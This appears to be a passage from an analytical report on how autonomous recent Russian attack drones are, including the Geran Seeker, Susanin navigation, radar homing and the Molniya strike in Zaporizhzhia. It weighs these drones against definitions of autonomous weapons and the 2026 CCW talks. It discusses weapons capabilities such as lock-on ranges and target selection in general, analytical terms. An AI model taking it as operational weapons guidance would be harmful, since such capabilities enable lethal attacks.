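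Some of the confusion may come from the V2U, a much smaller Russian attack drone that used a Jetson Orin before the MS001 appeared. In *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues (2025) relay DIU's report that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, and that an operator can also fly it over a mobile-phone link. Khrystoforov's article mentions that the Jetson had appeared in the V2U, then continues, "It is capable of autonomously searching for targets and striking them." "It" probably refers to the V2U, but a reader could easily take it to mean the new Shahed.

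### Has Russia put a Jetson in the Geran-2?

A search of published reports up to late November 2026 found no Jetson in a Russian-built Geran-2. Militarnyi's November round-up of Jetson finds covers the Molniya, the V2U and the S-71M Monochrome, an air-launched missile. The only Shahed-type drone in it is the Iranian one from June 2025.

Investigators have found Raspberry Pi computers in the tracking units of Russian-built drones. DIU recorded a Raspberry Pi 4 on the tracker board of a jet-powered Geran-3 in September 2025, according to War & Sanctions' *Microcomputer RASPBERRY PI 4* (2025). In January 2026 it still counted the tracking unit's Raspberry Pi as standard Geran equipment, according to ArmyInform's *DIU* (2026). Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* lists many chips and modules in the Geran-4 but no Jetson.

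These lists are incomplete, and a few experimental drones could have escaped notice. But Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (DIU) has strong reason to publicise a Jetson. When it found one in the Monochrome missile, it put the board in the headline of *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) and used it to argue for stronger sanctions. DIU would very likely have reported the same board in a drone that Russia launches by the thousand, so the lack of such a report is decent evidence that Jetsons are not standard equipment on the Geran-2. DIU was also more cautious about the missile than many writers have been about MS001, saying only that the board "may indicate" the use of AI.

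### The Geran Seeker

Russia appears to have used a cheaper computer to add automatic homing to the Geran family. On 30 June 2026 Beskrestnov described the Geran Seeker, a version that Russian forces had recently begun to publicise. It has several cameras and a mesh modem, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Flash explains features of Russian Shahed variant that can hit targets*. In Beskrestnov's example of an attack on a train, the pilot selects the locomotive from about 1 km away and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself, so a weak jammer on the locomotive is no longer enough to protect it.

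In the article's example, a person chooses the locomotive and the software follows it. This is operator-selected homing, although the article's headline describes the Seeker as hitting targets "without operator".

At 185 km/h, a Geran-2 would fly that last kilometre in about 19 seconds. A train moving at 60 km/h covers more than 300 metres in that time. The drone would miss if it flew to where the pilot last saw the locomotive, so it has to keep correcting its course.

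Beskrestnov thinks that the Seeker equipment may be on every version of the Geran, but the one he sees most often is the jet-powered Geran-4, which is much faster. In September he also gave longer distances for the lock-on. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reports them as 5 to 6 km for a locomotive or a single house in good weather, and up to 10 km for a ship, a shopping centre or a large warehouse. The time that the drone flies without needing an operator depends heavily on which of these figures is right:

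| Distance at lock-on | Geran-2 at 185 km/h | Geran-4 at 500 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 5 km | 97 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 6 km | 117 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 10 km | 195 seconds | 72 seconds |

The longer distances would need a narrower lens or a sharper camera than in the earlier example, and they leave more time for smoke or cloud to break the lock. These are the longest periods without control, because they assume that jamming cuts the link just after lock-on. While the link works, the operator can presumably still intervene.

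Euromaidan Press' *A $50 computer just flew Russia's newest jet drone* describes the same division of labour in attacks on the port of Chornomorsk in July 2026, when Geran-4s struck at least two grain ships. The operator locks the drone onto a ship, and a Raspberry Pi holds the lock despite jamming. A ship in port is relatively easy to track because it is large and hardly moves. The article relies on a drone analyst's description of the system and doesn't cite software from a recovered computer.

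DIU had not confirmed the automatic homing when Beskrestnov described it. According to Shevchuk's *Russia is deploying new 'Geran-Siker' drones*, DIU's entry for the Geran-4 listed a mesh modem, flight controller and navigation modules, but did not use the name Seeker or mention automatic guidance. That may be partly out of date, since in November Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, summarised DIU's specifications for a newer drone and compared its electronics with those of the "Geran-4 Seeker". The shared parts she lists are an inertial unit, an anti-jamming antenna, a tracker and a mesh modem, none of which shows that the drone can follow an object in a picture.

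The tracker's Raspberry Pi normally only reports the drone's own position. But a Pi is a plausible computer for the Seeker too, because following one patch of an image takes far less computing than searching every frame for many kinds of object. A Pi can also run a small detector, though slowly, so using the cheaper board doesn't rule out machine target selection.

### Navigation by pictures of the ground

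Russia has also begun to use cameras to work out where a drone is. On 5 October 2026 DIU disclosed a system called Susanin on an upgraded Geran-4. It corrects the route by comparing pictures from an optical sensor with a reference image in the computer's memory, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4 Gets Russian Engine and New Navigation System* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports a similar system on the Geran-5. Neither article mentions such a system on the Geran-2. Beskrestnov says ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation, and that Russia had already used similar technology on the Molniya, the V2U and the Lancet, another small attack drone.

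Susanin only has to recognise the ground at planned checkpoints. Kryzhanivska, drawing on Russian Telegram channels, explains that crews place these where the terrain has clear features, such as roads, rivers or the straight lines of a city. At each one, the computer matches the camera's view to its stored image and corrects the inertial unit's accumulated error. If it finds no reliable match, the drone continues on inertial navigation to the next checkpoint. Jammers can't interfere with the camera's images, but fog, heavy rain and darkness can. New buildings or floods make the stored images outdated, and open water, snowfields and steppe have almost no features to match.

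Russian sources claim that a final correction near the target brings the drone within a few metres. On 3 December 2026, however, 24 Kanal reported Beskrestnov's view that Susanin was still in field trials and imprecise. Even if it worked perfectly, people would still have chosen the place before launch. On the four-step scale, this is a stored route, followed using pictures instead of satellite signals. In the same article, though, 24 Kanal attributes the Geran-5's ability to fly without GPS to a built-in "artificial intelligence" module, so readers could easily think the drone chooses what to attack.

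### Homing on radar signals

DIU reported in August 2026 that Russia had begun fitting the Geran-2 itself with a different kind of seeker, a passive radar seeker, to find and attack Ukrainian air-defence systems and radar stations. A passive seeker transmits nothing. It receives a radar's pulses, works out their direction, and gives the flight controller a bearing to follow. It needs no camera, so it works in smoke and darkness, but it loses its signal if the crew switches the radar off. Anti-radar missiles have worked this way for decades.

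Such a seeker doesn't need AI, but it could leave more of the choice of target to the drone than the Seeker's camera does. A crew might program it to attack one radar whose position and signal they already know. They might also send it into an area to attack the first radar of a certain type it detects, in which case no person would have picked the specific target. DIU's announcement doesn't say which way Russia uses it.

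## How autonomous the drones are, and what follows for rules on autonomous weapons

Whether the radar-homing Geran-2 counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how its crew uses it and whose definition applies. No treaty defines the term. The three most important definitions in current debates all depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, but they differ enough that the same drone can qualify under one and not another.

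### Three definitions and four drones

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention", as quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026).

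The newest description of lethal autonomous weapon systems comes from a UN group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group adopted the text on 4 September 2026, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it. Paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

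Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how to read it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that a system's capabilities matter, not its intended purpose. Giving a weapon a class of targets, such as military trucks, doesn't exempt it if the software picks the individual truck. This doesn't apply to a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as one particular formation.

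The table applies the definitions to the four drones.

| Drone | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 with a pilot | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Geran Seeker, pilot picks the target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, unless the software can also pick targets |
| MS001 | Unknown without the software | Unknown without the software | Autonomous if the software can pick targets, even if nobody uses that function |
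| Radar-homing Geran-2 | Semi-autonomous against one chosen radar; autonomous if it picks among radars | Autonomous if it picks among radars | Autonomous if it is able to pick among radars, however the crew uses it |

The definitions differ most on the radar seeker. Suppose a crew sends the drone against one radar that it has already located, but the seeker could attack any radar of that type. The drone fits the directive's semi-autonomous category because the crew intends to hit only the radar it selected. Read literally, paragraph 25 still covers the drone, because the drone can choose a target itself. The directive isn't entirely clear either, since its definition of an autonomous weapon also uses the word "can". Armies have long had weapons like this. Israel's Harpy, which Sari lists among existing automated systems, circles over an area and attacks radars that match set parameters.

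The Seeker is hard to classify when it loses its lock on a target. If smoke hides the locomotive that the pilot chose and the software carries on towards its last known position, a person has still selected the target, but if the software searches for another locomotive and attacks that one, the machine has selected it. Published descriptions of the Seeker don't cover what it does after losing its lock. Jamming prevents the pilot from calling off the attack, but it doesn't by itself change the classification, because the pilot has already chosen the target.

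Paragraph 25 could also cover more than one drone at a time. In December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS still required a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. Sari points out in his EJIL: Talk! article that this could cover sensors that merely contribute to an attack. If a Geran acting as a relay ever used its own camera to find targets for other drones, it could count as part of an autonomous weapon without attacking anything. This is hypothetical, since the mesh network is known only to carry video and commands.

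### The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya, a much smaller drone, provides better evidence of machine target selection than any Geran. On 6 July 2026 one flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, it then chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks.

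Investigators noticed that the drones in these attacks had no antennas. Without a radio link, an operator couldn't have steered them or picked a target on the video. This doesn't show that the drones chose their own targets, because the original Geran-2 also flew without an operator, to stored coordinates. The Nvidia Jetson computer doesn't show it either, because a Jetson can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. This one apparently did, since investigators found terrain images in its memory.

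The drone's developers had left its code unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say it revealed which types of object they had trained the drone to recognise and attack. Code can also show whether the program waits for a person to confirm a target or passes it straight to the tracker, which can't be determined from the circuit board alone. MS001 carried a Jetson too, but it also had a modem, and nobody has published an analysis of its code. The same board therefore supports a much weaker claim about MS001's autonomy.

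Kramer's account of what the code contained comes from Ukrainian officials. The reporters saw debris from two of the AI-guided drones and photographed the computers, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. Because the drone hit a wall, no one can tell from the crash which object it had picked. The code wouldn't fully explain the choice either, since developers can see which categories a neural network has but may not be able to say why it chose one tank over another.

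Even so, this is machine target selection on the four-step scale, and all three definitions would cover it. People chose the station, the kinds of object to attack and when to launch, but the software selected the specific object. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". People selected the station, and the drone struck a wall.

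A second AI-generated entry, the OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine*, covers the Geran Seeker. It mentions "automatic target recognition and autonomous attack completion" and says the drones can strike even if the operator loses control. The description of attack completion matches Beskrestnov's, but the entry omits that in his example a pilot first selects the locomotive. It also lists deaths as a harm without identifying a specific attack. The OECD says these entries don't represent its official views, but anyone counting incidents in the database would put the Seeker and the Molniya in the same category.

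### Would a weapon that can see make fewer mistakes?

The laws of war place three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

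Machine selection causes the most difficulty for verification. Sari reads the ICRC's position as requiring the operator to complete verification before launch. He argues that this can't work for a weapon that picks its own target, because the duty concerns the actual object attacked, which nobody knows yet. A crew can check a satellite picture of a vehicle park before launch, but only the machine could check the truck that its software chooses twenty minutes later. Proportionality has the same problem, since it depends on who is near that truck at the time.

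Operator-selected homing is better in this respect, but perhaps not by much. A pilot who locks a Seeker onto a house from 5 or 6 km away has chosen the target, which is enough for the definitions. But the pilot may not be able to see whether people are in the yard, and if the link then fails, nobody can call off the attack when those people come into view.

There is also a reasonable case for putting AI in weapons. Some experts told Kramer that the law should eventually require it, because an artillery shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. The U.S. government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) similarly argues that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. The original Geran-2, like an unguided bomb, could not detect that a target such as an air-defence truck had driven away during the flight.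 Software that looked for the truck and steered the drone into an empty field if it found none would be an improvement.

We don't know how often such software makes mistakes in combat, and one drone hitting a wall isn't enough to tell. The argument also assumes that the attacker gave the weapon a lawful target. If the target is a civilian object, a better sensor only makes the unlawful attack more accurate. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. A petrol station can become a lawful target if an army uses it, but Kramer reports no sign that this one had been used that way.

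An ICRC proposal (2026) would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military whatever anyone is doing with them. An air-defence radar qualifies and a propane tank doesn't, so the rule could allow a radar-homing Geran-2 but not the Zaporizhzhia Molniya. Its practical advantage is that software can recognise a type of radar much more easily than it can work out whether an army is using a petrol station. The rule wouldn't apply to a Seeker whose pilot picks a civilian train, although the ordinary rule of distinction would.

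Accountability is the other main worry. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law governs human decisions and doesn't fit weapons that attack without them. This gap is real when software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, because nobody meant to attack an ambulance. It is narrower in Zaporizhzhia, where people chose a petrol station as the target, and the difficulty is identifying them and bringing them to court.

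Ukraine has used self-targeting drones too. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years ago, probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets, and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Such an attack may be lawful if only soldiers are in the area, but that depends entirely on someone having checked.

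### The talks in Geneva

The UN expert group met on 2–6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) says that all 128 parties to the CCW agreed on the resulting text. Many observers had expected less, because any one state can block a decision, but the agreement is limited. The group's mandate was to describe elements of a possible instrument, not to negotiate a treaty. A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September the chair dropped a paragraph because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which implies treaty language. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for going further.

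According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and wouldn't lead to a binding treaty. It also insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Without that access, paragraph 25 would be hard to enforce, because an inspector who can't read the software can't tell whether a drone only follows targets or also picks them. A crew could also load different software after the inspection.

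The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November and had to decide whether to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened over the final night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status.

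Løvold supports a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States. He gives stronger evidence against Russia, listing its specific objections but describing American resistance mostly in general terms. But both governments have long opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. The United States is also revising its own policy. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, and he raised concerns about faster fielding and compressed testing. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions.

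Løvold's account doesn't include Ukraine's position. Ukraine has conflicting interests, because a treaty might restrain Russia's drones but would also limit the ones Ukraine is testing.

Support for rules is much wider outside the consensus process. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, reports that 161 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2024. The next resolution, whose approach the campaign calls modest, got 156 votes (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Neither resolution is binding. Midway through the review conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but states will now miss that date.

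Campaigners and academics cited the drones in Ukraine more visibly than diplomats did. A Stop Killer Robots briefing for states (2026) linked to reporting on them, and three days before the conference Castellanos-Jankiewicz cited the deaths of three people in Zaporizhzhia. On 3 September, two months after those deaths, delegations from Switzerland to Canada gave their first reactions to the draft report. They talked about the balance of the text, and none of them mentioned the Geran, the Molniya or Zaporizhzhia.

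### Nvidia's boards and export controls

In its statement to Kramer, Nvidia described the Jetson as an ordinary consumer product for students, software developers and startups. The company doesn't sell it in Russia, but acknowledged that resellers make it widely available. Both points are plausible, because a pocket-sized board that costs a few hundred dollars can pass through several small dealers before it reaches a drone factory, and the first buyer may have had a legitimate use for it.

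Export controls can stop Nvidia and its authorised distributors from selling directly to a Russian arms maker. They can also make large orders conspicuous, so the arms maker has to buy in small lots and pay middlemen. If a board recovered from a wreck still has a legible serial number, the manufacturer may be able to identify the distributor that first received it, and governments can then pursue the dealers further down the supply chain.

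If smuggling raised the price of a board from $500 to $1,500, the extra $1,000 would add about 1.4% to the cost of a $70,000 Geran-2, too little to matter much to Russia. But $1,000 would buy an ordinary Molniya, so expensive boards could limit how many of these small drones Russia equips with AI.

Controls on hardware can't stop the software from spreading, because once developers have trained a detector, they can copy it to every new board for free, and customs officers have nothing to intercept. The UN text doesn't address this problem. Armenia told the United Nations meeting that it would have liked the draft to cover the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons, but even such a provision would have concerned weapons more than the ordinary computers inside them.

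Russia also has a substitute for the Jetson. Its drones already carry Raspberry Pi computers, which are cheaper and even easier to buy. If analysts are right that a Pi keeps the Geran-4 locked onto a ship, then even without Jetsons, Russia could build drones that home in on a target chosen by a pilot.
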